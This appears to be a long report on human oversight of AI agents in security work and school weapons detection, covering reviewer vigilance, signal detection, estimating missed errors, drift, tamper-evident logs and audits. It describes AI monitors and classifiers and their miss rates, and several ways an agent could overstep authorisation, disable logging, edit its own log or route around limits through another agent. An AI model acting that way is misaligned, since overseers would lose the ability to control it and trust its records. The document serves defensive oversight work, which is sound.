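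The jumps in Mackworth's clock test vanished at once, but a security alert stays on the screen until someone deals with it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, draws the same distinction for medical images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) found no decline in a trial of breast screening among about 1.2 million women in England, where two people read each X-ray. For half the batches, the second reader worked through the images in a different order, so that the two readers would not be tired at the same point. This made no difference to the number of cancers found.

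The evidence about security analysts is weaker. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in an analyst's accuracy as *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is accuracy at time *t* in the shift. Their evidence is analysts' own accounts of working under constant false alarms. To find out whether it has this problem, a team will have to compare its analysts' accuracy early and late in their shifts.

Recent experience may matter as much as the hour. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a hint at most. If the pattern is real, an analyst who has just caught the agent in a mistake will be more careful for a case or two and then relax.

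### Rare errors and the reviewer's threshold

People miss a target more often when it is rare, even if it is no harder to see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

Wolfe describes a similar result with radiologists. His team had them read a set of 100 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the team also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal screening work over many months. In North American screening, only three or four women in a thousand have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30 percent of the inserted cancers, more than double their miss rate when they read the 100 cases as a separate set. They also raised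 somewhat fewer false alarms.

Fewer false alarms together with more misses suggests that the reviewers had changed how much evidence they wanted. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding on uncertain evidence, makes this precise. Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. Harmless cases average 0 and real threats average *d*′, both with a standard deviation of 1, so a larger *d*′ means the two are easier to tell apart. The reviewer reports a threat when the impression exceeds a threshold *c*. Then

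miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d*′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With *d*′ = 2.5 and a threshold of 1.25, the reviewer misses 11 percent of threats and wrongly flags 11 percent of harmless cases. Raising the threshold to 2 increases misses to 31 percent and cuts false alarms to 2 percent. The reviewer can tell threats from harmless cases as well as before, but now demands stronger evidence. Wolfe thinks such a shift is an important part of the effect, though not all of it.

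The shift is reasonable for someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible. If a share *p* of cases are threats, a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*c* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) ln[(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pM*)]

When 1 percent of cases are threats and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 3.1, and the reviewer misses 72 percent of threats. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold goes back to 1.25. A manager who only counts an analyst's mistakes treats both kinds as equally harmful, which encourages the analyst to miss attacks.

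People who review an agent's actions are looking for its mistakes, which may be rare. If the agent isolates the right machine 98 times in 100, only 2 percent of the isolations under review are mistakes. Improving the agent to 99.5 percent lowers this to 0.5 percent, and the reviewer will probably miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes because they are rarer. The improvement may still be worthwhile. Even if the reviewer's miss rate rose from 30 to 50 percent, undetected mistakes would fall from 0.6 to 0.25 per hundred isolations.

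Researchers have found the prevalence effect in people who read cervical cell samples and in newly trained airport screeners, so it probably affects security analysts too. The size of the effect may differ for analysts, because they mostly read text and logs and can look for more evidence when unsure.

### A clarinet that passed human review

Reviewers can also set their threshold for confirming a threat too low. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, by Jacobs, describes a false alarm at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo. The school used software from ZeroEyes, whose analysts must confirm every suspected gun before anyone alerts the school or the police. The software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the human check did not stop the alert. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon,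 so the student may have been holding the clarinet like one.

An analyst who dismisses a real gun could lead to deaths and ruin the company. If the analyst forwards an alert and the gun turns out to be a clarinet, the school has to lock its doors. In the formula, *M* is enormous for the analyst and *F* is close to zero, so the analyst's best threshold is very low. The Kenwood case fits this reading, since Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert and the school district, which would have to deal with a false alarm, cancelled it.

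The clarinet case alone doesn't show how well ZeroEyes' analysts filter alerts. They might reject 99 alerts in 100 or hardly any, and Jacobs reports that the company has released little data on accuracy or false alarms. Before renewing the $250,000 service, the district could reasonably ask how many alerts the software raised, how many the analysts forwarded and how many of those showed real guns.

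### More than anyone can read

All these reviewers at least looked at the case. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01 percent of AI agents' activity at OpenAI and Anthropic reaches human safety review. For OpenAI, they rely on the company's report about its internal coding agents, which implies that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the agents' work records went to a reviewer. Anthropic does not publish a total, so they worked backwards:

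- Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week.
- The flags make up one or two in every thousand transcripts, so the total is 50 to 100 million.
- People review about 50 a week, which is 0.00005 to 0.0001 percent of the total.

Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. The estimate also covers only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out engineers who look at an agent's work while doing their own.

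Reading a tiny share of transcripts can be enough if the monitors choose the right cases, but the reviewers then depend on that choice. Suppose that 100 of a week's transcripts show serious misbehaviour and the monitors flag 90 of them. If staff picked 50 flags at random each week, they would read one of the serious cases about every 22 weeks. Reading every flag at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. In practice, further AI filtering and summarising narrows the flags to the 50 that staff read. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising or the human review that follows.

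Overloaded people take shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues report that security analysts turn off whole classes of alerts, skim by severity and rely too much on the tool's severity score. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. But the silent defects in the coding study also passed their tests.

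The amount of work to review is also growing. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code in 41 percent of sessions. Code produced this way introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who receive repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper and reports no new measurements. The 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code users cannot show whether approval fatigue occurs, for the reason given earlier. A better test would be whether the same users refuse fewer unsafe requests as the number of requests grows.

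### Remedies and their evidence

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer cannot anchor on that answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar techniques on 199 people and found that they reduced acceptance of wrong AI suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants tended to dislike the techniques that worked best. But experts who already give the machine too little weight, like the radiologists, may hold even more firmly to an answer they have written down.

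Having analysts judge cases without seeing the agent's conclusion hardly works for live alarms, because an analyst who opens an alert already knows what the agent concluded. It works better for past cases. A team could take 20 of them, some in which the agent isolated a server and some in which it did nothing, remove the agent's scores and decisions, and have an analyst judge them. At ten minutes each, that would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

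Most of the 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) preferred fewer approvals. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. These preferences don't show which kind of review catches errors, and 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

The stronger argument for fewer approvals is that they can raise the prevalence of errors among the actions people review. The earlier agent takes 200 actions a day. If two are wrong, and people review only ten actions that include one of the errors, the share of errors in the reviewer's queue rises from 1 to 10 percent. But the other error goes through without review. Silent defects are especially likely to escape review because they give no outward sign that would get them selected for it.

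Limits set in advance can contain some of the damage from errors that reviewers miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers already set such limits by restricting an agent before it starts and planning the work with it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. Mackworth's experiments support this, since volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest maintained their initial performance. The breast-screening trial gives reason to expect less benefit when the material stays on the screen. Each handover also takes time, because the new analyst has to learn what the last one knew. Rotation therefore seems most useful for people who watch a live feed and least useful in the middle of an investigation. It doesn't solve the problem of low prevalence, because errors are just as rare for a fresh reviewer.

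People who rely on a machine may lose the skill they need to correct it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22 percent of procedures, down from 28 percent before. The study was not randomized, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Skill in the task itself seems to matter more than experience with AI. In a coding study, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

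None of this proves that scheduled practice restores the skill, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of it in agent oversight. The best support comes from Wolfe's team. Most of the remedies they tried against the prevalence effect failed, but a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help people in a later session where targets were rare. Some evidence suggests that such practice helps at airports too. Airports also project false weapons onto live X-ray images, a method covered in a later section. Feedback may have helped the programmers as well. After they saw their results from the first three tasks, their success rate on silent defects rose from 28 to 51 percent, although some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks.

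For a security team, this suggests an hour-long exercise in which analysts work through old cases without the agent's help and learn the right answer after each one. Perhaps half the cases would contain real attacks. General warnings are a poor substitute for this practice. One of the teacher study's researchers told Monash Business School that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

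### Where human review helps

Adding a person can make a system less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in a psychology magazine, concludes that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. It imagines a medical tool that is right in 90 percent of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80 percent. If the doctors correct four of its ten errors per hundred cases but spoil five of its 90 right answers, accuracy falls to 89 percent. In general, if the system's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *q* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, review improves accuracy only when

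*eq* > (1 − *e*)*s*

As the system improves, *e* shrinks and the reviewer can afford to spoil fewer right answers.

The costs of the two mistakes matter too. In the earlier example, reconnecting an infected server cost €200,000 and leaving a healthy one offline for a day cost €20,000. If two isolations in 100 are wrong and the analyst reverses both, the company saves €40,000, but reconnecting one infected server would cancel the savings from reviewing 500 isolations.

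Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the system lacks. In the radiologists' experiment, contextual information improved performance, but the AI's predictions did not. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow recommendations based on wrong scores, probably because they could also draw on the call and the family's records.

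Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to weigh AI predictions correctly, it is usually best to give each case to the AI alone or to a person alone. A security team could divide its work similarly, sending analysts the cases where local knowledge matters, such as a server in the middle of a migration. The analyst on the file server recognised the administrator's script within four minutes because the team knew about such jobs. Once the company connects its change calendar to the agent, the analyst will have less to add on planned maintenance and can spend the time on activity the calendar doesn't list.

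## Monitoring performance between audits

The error rates of a system and its reviewers can change within weeks of an audit, so a security team has to keep measuring both while the system runs.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure for this. On the network with one million events and ten attacks a day, the detector makes about 1,000 mistakes a day, nearly all false alarms, so it is 99.9 percent accurate. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss all ten attacks and be 99.999 percent accurate.

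Reporting false-alarm and miss rates separately solves this problem, but both rates still depend on which cases are tested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that checks a coding agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

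Even the 17 percent miss rate is uncertain, because nine misses in 52 cases fit a true rate from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic took those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may well do worse on those.

One rate can also improve while the other gets worse. The classifier's fast first stage, used alone, blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the real overreaching ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the misses. A team that tracked only false alarms would have overlooked the increase in misses.

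### What to count

| Measure | What the team records |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Wrong actions, by type of action and by who was affected |
| Misses found later | Attacks the system let pass, and how people found them |
| Reversals | Actions that people undid, and why |
| Harm before reversal | Hours lost, people affected, severity |
| Queue | Alerts waiting, and the age of the oldest |
| Review time | Time spent on each case against the time available |

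The breakdown by type of action matters because common, mild actions can hide mistakes in rare, serious ones. Suppose that in one month the agent makes 900 people log in again, 18 of them wrongly; isolates 90 laptops, nine wrongly; and isolates ten servers, four wrongly. Overall, 3.1 percent of its actions are wrong, but 40 percent of its server isolations are wrong.

Breaking the figures down by group can reveal unfairness that no single case would show, as Gaube and colleagues point out. According to the Banner, the Inspector General found no bias at Kenwood because the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. But software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if the cameras take worse pictures of dark-skinned students in poor light. To test for this, the district would have to compare false alerts per student across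 groups and adjust for the number of cameras, since a school with twice as many cameras may get twice as many false alerts.

Counting reversals gives every mistake the same weight, so the team also needs to measure harm. One person loses ten hours when a laptop is offline for that long, while forty users together lose about 37 hours when the file server is offline for 55 minutes on a Monday morning. A severity scale works better for harm that can't be measured in hours. Anthropic had an AI model grade flagged coding sessions from 0, for a reversible change in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Unrequested harm of at least that severity appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users choose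 their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

The team also has to keep flags separate from confirmed mistakes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a monitor that can stop an AI agent, warns that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. If three analysts review 144 of 1,010 alarms, the team should record the other 866 as unreviewed, because counting them as harmless would hide any attack among them.

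A team can calculate a limit for its alert queue in advance. Three analysts who take ten minutes per alert finish 18 an hour. If an intruder needs 29 minutes to reach a second machine and the review takes ten, an alert can wait 19 minutes. The analysts finish about six others in that time, so the limit is about six alerts. With 90 alerts in the queue, a new one would wait five hours.

### Estimating the misses nobody sees

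Many misses come to light because someone got hurt. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through AI entry scanners made by Evolv and later attacked a classmate with it, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. In the 2025 Nashville school shooting, Omnilert's detection software was running, but the company says the gunman did not brandish the pistol in view of a connected camera. The software may have worked as designed, but it still missed the gun. The team should therefore count misses against all threats that occurred, including those its sensors could not pick up.

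If the system misses a knife in a backpack and the knife is never taken out, nobody learns of the miss. To estimate the number of such misses, the team draws a random sample of the events the system let pass, and an analyst examines each one in full from the original records, without seeing the system's score. If the system let *N* events pass and a sample of *n* contains *k* misses, the estimated total is *Nk*/*n*.

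Checking a random sample of the events that a detector lets pass works badly when attacks are rare. Suppose a network has ten attacks a day and the detection rate has fallen to 90 percent, so that one attack a day is missed among about 999,000 passed events. Analysts who examined 1,000 of those events at random every day would find a missed attack about once every 1,000 days. If a day's sample contains no missed attacks, the team can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 passed events are attacks. That would allow for nearly 3,000 missed attacks a day.

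Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes the work manageable. Suppose that 80 percent of missed attacks are among the 1,000 events a day that score just below the alarm threshold. If analysts examine 20 of those events a day, they will find a miss about every two months. If they instead chose 20 a day at random from all one million events, they would wait about 137 years. Each miss they find just below the threshold represents about 50, because they examine one in 50 of those events. They still need a small random sample of the remaining events, since an attacker who has learned to look harmless will score far below the threshold.

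The team needs a signal that narrows the search. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. A signal of that strength halves the number of conversations reviewers must read to find each violation, but on a network with one miss in a million events, they would still have to check about 500,000 events to find each miss. A targeted sample also overstates how common misses are overall unless the team corrects for how it chose the cases.

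A team can estimate the agent's detection rate without sampling by checking how many of the attacks people discovered by other means it had flagged. If customers, outside investigators and the team's own searches turn up ten attacks in a year and the agent had flagged eight of them, its detection rate is about 80 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because attacks that are easy for people to find may also be easy for the agent to find. OpenAI made a similar comparison for the monitor on its internal coding agents. According to AI News, the monitor did better than employees' own reports. It also raised no alerts of the highest severity in about five months, while checking tens of millions of agent runs. That could mean nothing so serious happened, or that the monitor missed it.

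### What the public figures on school weapons detection show

Baltimore's city school system has Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. Officials told a city council committee that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and alert on roughly 30 percent of them, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 155 per school, and nearly all are for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next.

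If each bag check takes 30 seconds, these figures mean that staff spend 35 hours on checks every morning. But they don't show whether the scanners make the schools safer. The school system's chief of staff believes that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, but the record would look the same if students had never brought weapons, or if weapons had passed through undetected.

Searching a random sample of the bags that the scanners had cleared would help distinguish between these explanations, but it would seriously intrude on privacy. About 9,800 entries a day raise no alert. Even if staff searched 3,000 of those bags over a term and found no weapons, the true rate could still be as high as about one weapon per 1,000 bags, or ten a day.

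The Omnilert figures come from neighbouring Baltimore County. Matthews reports that the Inspector General found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the software's initial flags. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same alerts, then out of 10,000 initial flags, 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

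The students suing over the Kenwood incident cite the investigation as showing that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives. Matthews rightly objects that some alerts showed replica guns or objects worth a closer look. The software should flag a realistic toy gun, even though the student may need a conversation with a teacher rather than a police response. The figures leave out the number of harmless images the software searched, so nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate from them. They also leave out guns the software missed and real guns the monitoring staff filtered out.

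According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90 percent probability that the object at Kenwood was a gun. One mistake at that score doesn't show that the scores are unreliable, because a well-calibrated system is wrong in about one in ten such alerts. The district could check calibration by grouping all its alerts by score and counting how many in each group showed a gun or a replica. If only a few of the alerts near 90 percent showed either, the score is misleading the staff who see it.

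Companies' own totals can be even harder to interpret. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", a total that does not separate the two. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but that their success in real use is still unknown.

### Reading the override rate

The override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers override, means little without the system's error rate. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions, 2 percent of them wrong, and reviewers override 0.1 percent. That makes 200 errors and 10 overrides, so even if every override is correct, 190 errors go uncorrected.

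Raising the override rate to 2 percent would not prove that review had improved. The reviewers might have corrected all 200 errors, or they might have overturned 200 right decisions and left every error in place. With the earlier symbols for the system's error rate (*e*), the share of errors corrected (*q*) and the share of right decisions spoiled (*s*), the override rate is

*eq* + (1 − *e*)*s*

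and many combinations of *q* and *s* give the same result. At an override rate of 10 percent, at least 800 of the 1,000 overrides must be mistakes if the system is still wrong only 2 percent of the time. Otherwise the system has become worse since the team last measured it. To find out which, someone who does not know what the reviewers decided can judge a random sample of overridden decisions and another of accepted ones.

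Trends in approval rates are just as ambiguous. The 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code users was up from 93 percent in Anthropic's first account of its automatic mode. The refusal rate had fallen by more than half, but that alone does not show that users had become less careful. Anthropic has more direct evidence of inattention from a test in which paid reviewers refused only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. It also found that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they at least do not approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so the rejection rate for plans does not measure the same kind of care as the refusal rate for commands.

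In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which is about research at AI companies, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking defects in AI-generated work by the level of oversight it received. A security team could do the same for isolations, separating those an analyst approved beforehand, those an analyst checked afterwards and those nobody checked. If the approved isolations are wrong as often as the unchecked ones, approval may be adding nothing, or analysts may be getting harder cases, so the team should compare similar cases. Chan and colleagues also recommend reading several metrics together, since each has weaknesses. For example, a rise in defects is more worrying if the company has also begun using AI for more high-stakes decisions.

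### Signs that reviewers can do their job

Ghanem sets out seven conditions for effective review and a way to check each:

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without the machine and practises regularly | Share of planted faults caught unaided |
| Time | The window for a decision is longer than a competent review | Median review time against the window; queue length |
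| Information | The reviewer can see the evidence, its source, the machine's uncertainty and the envelope | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement first | The reviewer records an opinion before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | Reliability varies and planted faults appear, so reviewers keep checking | Catch rate over time; override rate against the machine's error rate |
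| Independence | The reviewer and the accountable owner are outside the team that builds or runs the models | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | A tested stop works before serious harm occurs | Time to halt in exercises; drill records |

Some of these indicators need more detail than Ghanem gives. If the median review time is eight minutes, almost half of the reviews could still miss a 15-minute window, so the team should also report the share of reviews that miss it.

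Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. That is a reasonable conclusion when the person has seen many decisions, but an unfair one when they have seen only a few. If the machine is wrong 2 percent of the time, a reviewer who sees 50 decisions has a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors. That chance falls below 5 percent after about 150 decisions.

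### Drift and alarm thresholds

Drift is a change over time that makes earlier measurements a poor guide to how the system performs now. It can come from the system, its data or its attackers.

A vendor's update can change the system overnight. The team can detect such changes by running each new version on a fixed set of past cases with known answers. If the old version caught 396 of 400 attacks and the new one catches 380, the detection rate has fallen from 99 to 95 percent. When the model behind an agent or its checker changes, Ghanem also wants the team to retest whether the two fail together.

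The data can change while the software stays the same. If the company adopts a backup program that renames files in bulk, false alarms will jump, and the team will probably notice within a day.

Changes in attackers' methods are harder to spot, because missed attacks raise no alarms. The fixed set of past cases does not help either, since it contains only old methods. The team has to keep adding recent attacks, including those other organisations report, and track those results separately.

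These difficulties are widespread. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, draws on three practitioner workshops and a literature review, all conducted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the consultancy iason, the report found, among other things, that it is hard to detect drift, obtain reliable correct answers for comparison and manage logs scattered across many systems.

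Because nobody can watch every chart all day, the team sets thresholds at which the monitoring system alerts someone. Suppose the agent isolates 100 machines a week and an average of two isolations are wrong. A threshold of five wrong isolations a week would trigger an alert by chance about one week in 20, and a threshold of six about one week in 65. But if the true error rate tripled to 6 percent, the lower threshold would trigger an alert in 72 percent of weeks and the higher one in 56 percent. The team might choose five for servers, where noticing the problem a week late would do more harm, and six for laptops.

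The team also needs a lower limit on daily alarms. If the count falls from 1,010 to 300 overnight, a broken data feed is a more likely cause than a sudden drop in attacks.

The automatic mode of Anthropic's Claude Code stops the agent and alerts the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total within a session. If no user is available, the software ends the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 blocks, so a very long session could stop without any real danger. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but they probably are not, because an agent that retries a blocked action in a similar way is likely to trigger the same false alarm again.

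A threshold also needs a set response and a named person to carry it out. If too many servers are wrongly isolated, for example, the shift lead might suspend server isolation until someone has found the cause.

### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

To find the cause, investigators need to know what the agent knew at the time. For the file server, the record should contain:

- the time of each step, from clocks that agree with one another
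- the inputs the agent had at 2:14, and any it should have had but lacked, such as the change calendar
- the agent's version, its score for the activity and the threshold it applied
- the version of the envelope in force and the agent's control state
- the action, its target, and every person or system that received the alarm
- what each reviewer saw, decided and gave as a reason, with times
- the reversal, the check that it worked, and the later verdict on whether the agent was right.

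The record has to include copies of the inputs, because the originals change. If someone adds the administrator's script to the calendar after the agent has acted, an investigator who checks the calendar later would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. All the entries for an incident also need a shared incident number, or the investigator will have to guess which entries in the agent's log match those in the login system's.

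Storing full records of a million events a day may cost too much. The team could keep full records of every action the system takes and short records of events it lets pass. But the random sample for estimating misses also needs full records, so the software has to select that sample as events happen.

The record should include an AI agent's explanation of its own action, but keep it separate from the facts. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. An investigator can take a similar precaution by working out what happened from the commands before reading the explanation.

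The agent must also be unable to alter its own log. Anthropic's default rules require the classifier to block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions, but the classifier misses some dangerous actions, so it is not enough to protect the log. It is safer to send each record to a separate system where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them.

A hash chain makes tampering by anyone else detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. The logging system computes the code for each record *r*ᵢ from the record and the previous code:

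*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone later alters the record for 2:14, its code and every code after it will no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every code, so the company should regularly send the latest code to an outside party that keeps its own copy.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. The team can look for such events by comparing the agent's log with records that other equipment makes independently. If the network switch shows that the file server lost its connections at 2:14 and the agent's log has no entry for that time, either the agent disconnected the server without logging it or something else did.

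## Periodic audits: what to examine and how often

Monitoring tracks only what the team has decided to measure. An audit is a structured examination of decisions, records and controls by someone independent of the people who run the system. It can find faults that nobody thought to measure. For example, if the agent's account has permission to shut down the payroll database but the agent never uses it, every monitoring chart will look normal.

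### Choosing what to examine

The auditor first writes down the scope, including the period, the versions of the agent, the types of action and the other systems that respond to the agent's alarms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit report list whatever the auditor left out and why, including anything the company refused to show. Their advice is for companies that build the most advanced AI models, but it applies equally to a security team. They also warn that a narrow scope can let an organisation technically meet a commitment while serious risks go unexamined. An audit that covered only the file server's agent would miss the login system that locked the administrator's account after the analyst had cleared the alarm. The auditor should therefore be free to widen the scope during the audit.

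Next, the auditor should personally draw a sample of decisions from records that the operators cannot edit, including some events that the agent allowed. The auditor should set the pass mark before seeing any results.

The sample size depends on how low an error rate the company wants to show. If the agent errs at rate *p* and its errors are independent, the chance that *n* decisions contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an auditor finds no errors in 300 decisions, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 decisions without an error. At ten minutes per decision, one auditor would need 500 hours, or about three months, to review them.

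Requiring zero errors also means that good systems will often fail the audit. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of making 3,000 decisions without an error. A plan that allows one error needs about 4,750 decisions to support the same claim. The auditor has to choose a plan before sampling begins, because extending the sample after each failure would eventually let a poor system pass.

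Random samples work badly for rare, serious actions. In the earlier example, the agent took 1,000 actions a month, including ten server isolations, four of them wrong. Over a quarter, that makes 3,000 actions, including 30 isolations, 12 of them wrong. A random sample of 300 actions would contain about three isolations and have a 28 percent chance of missing all 12 mistakes. Reviewing all 30 isolations instead takes five hours.

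Auditors can establish what happened last quarter by reviewing all 30 server isolations, but 30 cases are too few to predict the agent's future error rate precisely. Even if all 30 had been right, the agent's underlying error rate on servers could be nearly 10 percent. Because isolating a server is a serious action, the auditor should also test the agent on spare servers.

### Judging the decisions again

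Two auditors then each judge every sampled case from the original records, without seeing the agent's conclusion or each other's. Comparing the wrong decisions they find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 wrong decisions and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. The first auditor caught 80 percent of the errors the second found, so the 12 are probably about 80 percent of all the errors, which would make the total 15. Together they found 14, which leaves about one undiscovered. The number missed is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one auditor to see tends to be hard for the other.

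A clean sample is also weaker evidence when auditors miss errors. If the auditors overlook 30 percent of errors, 3,000 apparently clean decisions show only that the error rate is below about 0.14 percent.

Auditors should judge whether each decision was right and whether it was reasonable given what the agent or analyst knew at the time. Isolating the file server was wrong, but it was reasonable if the agent had no access to the change calendar at 2:14. In that case, the company should fix the connection to the calendar; otherwise, it should fix the detector.

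### Permissions and interviews

A sample of decisions cannot reveal a permission the agent has never used, so the auditor lists what the agent's account can do and compares the list with the written envelope. The example envelope had 180 combinations of asset, time, data and response. A script can try each one against dummy machines and accounts, and the auditor then checks whether any forbidden combination went through.

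An auditor can easily overlook two faults in this check. If the agent uses one account for several jobs, the broadest permission granted for any job applies to all of them. The agent may also be able to get around a limit by asking another agent to act for it. The auditor should also look for outdated labels, for example by checking what runs on machines labelled "test". Checking 50 machines takes a day or two.

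Interviews show how people work when the written procedure doesn't fit. The auditor might ask a night analyst to demonstrate how to reconnect a server, or ask when someone last reversed one of the agent's decisions and what happened afterwards. Interviews at Kenwood before the incident might have shown that principals did not know whom to contact about an alert.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this part of an audit, with entries for each overseer's authority, tasks and reporting lines. When they filled it in for an AI hiring system, they noticed that two people officially shared the oversight and that each could leave the work to the other.

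The auditor should choose whom to interview. Suppose that three of 40 employees know the team routinely ignores a certain class of alert. If the auditor picks eight employees at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 50 percent, but it may be close to zero if the head of the team picks the eight.

### Findings, deadlines and the retest

A finding should lead to an immediate limit on the agent as well as a repair, because the fault stays dangerous until someone has fixed it. Findings for the file server's owner might look like this:

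| Finding | Limit until repaired | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account can revoke credentials across the company | Remove the permission | Same day | The auditor tries to revoke a dummy credential through the agent's account |
| The agent cannot see the change calendar | A person approves server isolations | 30 days | The auditor enters a dummy migration and runs it on a spare server |
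| Two night analysts could not find the second stop channel | A trained colleague joins the night shift | 14 days | Each analyst uses the channel without help |

Each finding also needs a named person who will fix the problem. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft and respond to its conclusions, as long as the auditor records the responses and keeps control over the conclusions. They want the board to receive the full report, even if outsiders get only a summary.

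The auditor retests a repair by repeating the test that failed, because a closed ticket shows only that someone believes the repair worked. Waiting for new cases can take too long. Showing an error rate below 10 percent requires 29 server isolations without an error, which takes about three months at ten a month. Replaying old cases through the repaired agent is faster, but they need to include some that its builders did not use for the repair.

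Kang and colleagues show how one event can lead to several audit findings. In their scenario of a mass lockout after clocks drifted apart, the agent fails on the envelope because the company had not provided for maintenance, and on human intervention because a person heard of the case only after the agent had revoked the credentials. The audit also finds that nobody had tested the agent on clock drift or capped the number of accounts it could lock. Fixing the clocks would not have corrected any of these faults.

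### What the interval costs

A hidden fault lasts until an audit finds it. *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) describes the same problem in machinery, where a hidden failure goes unnoticed until the next periodic inspection.

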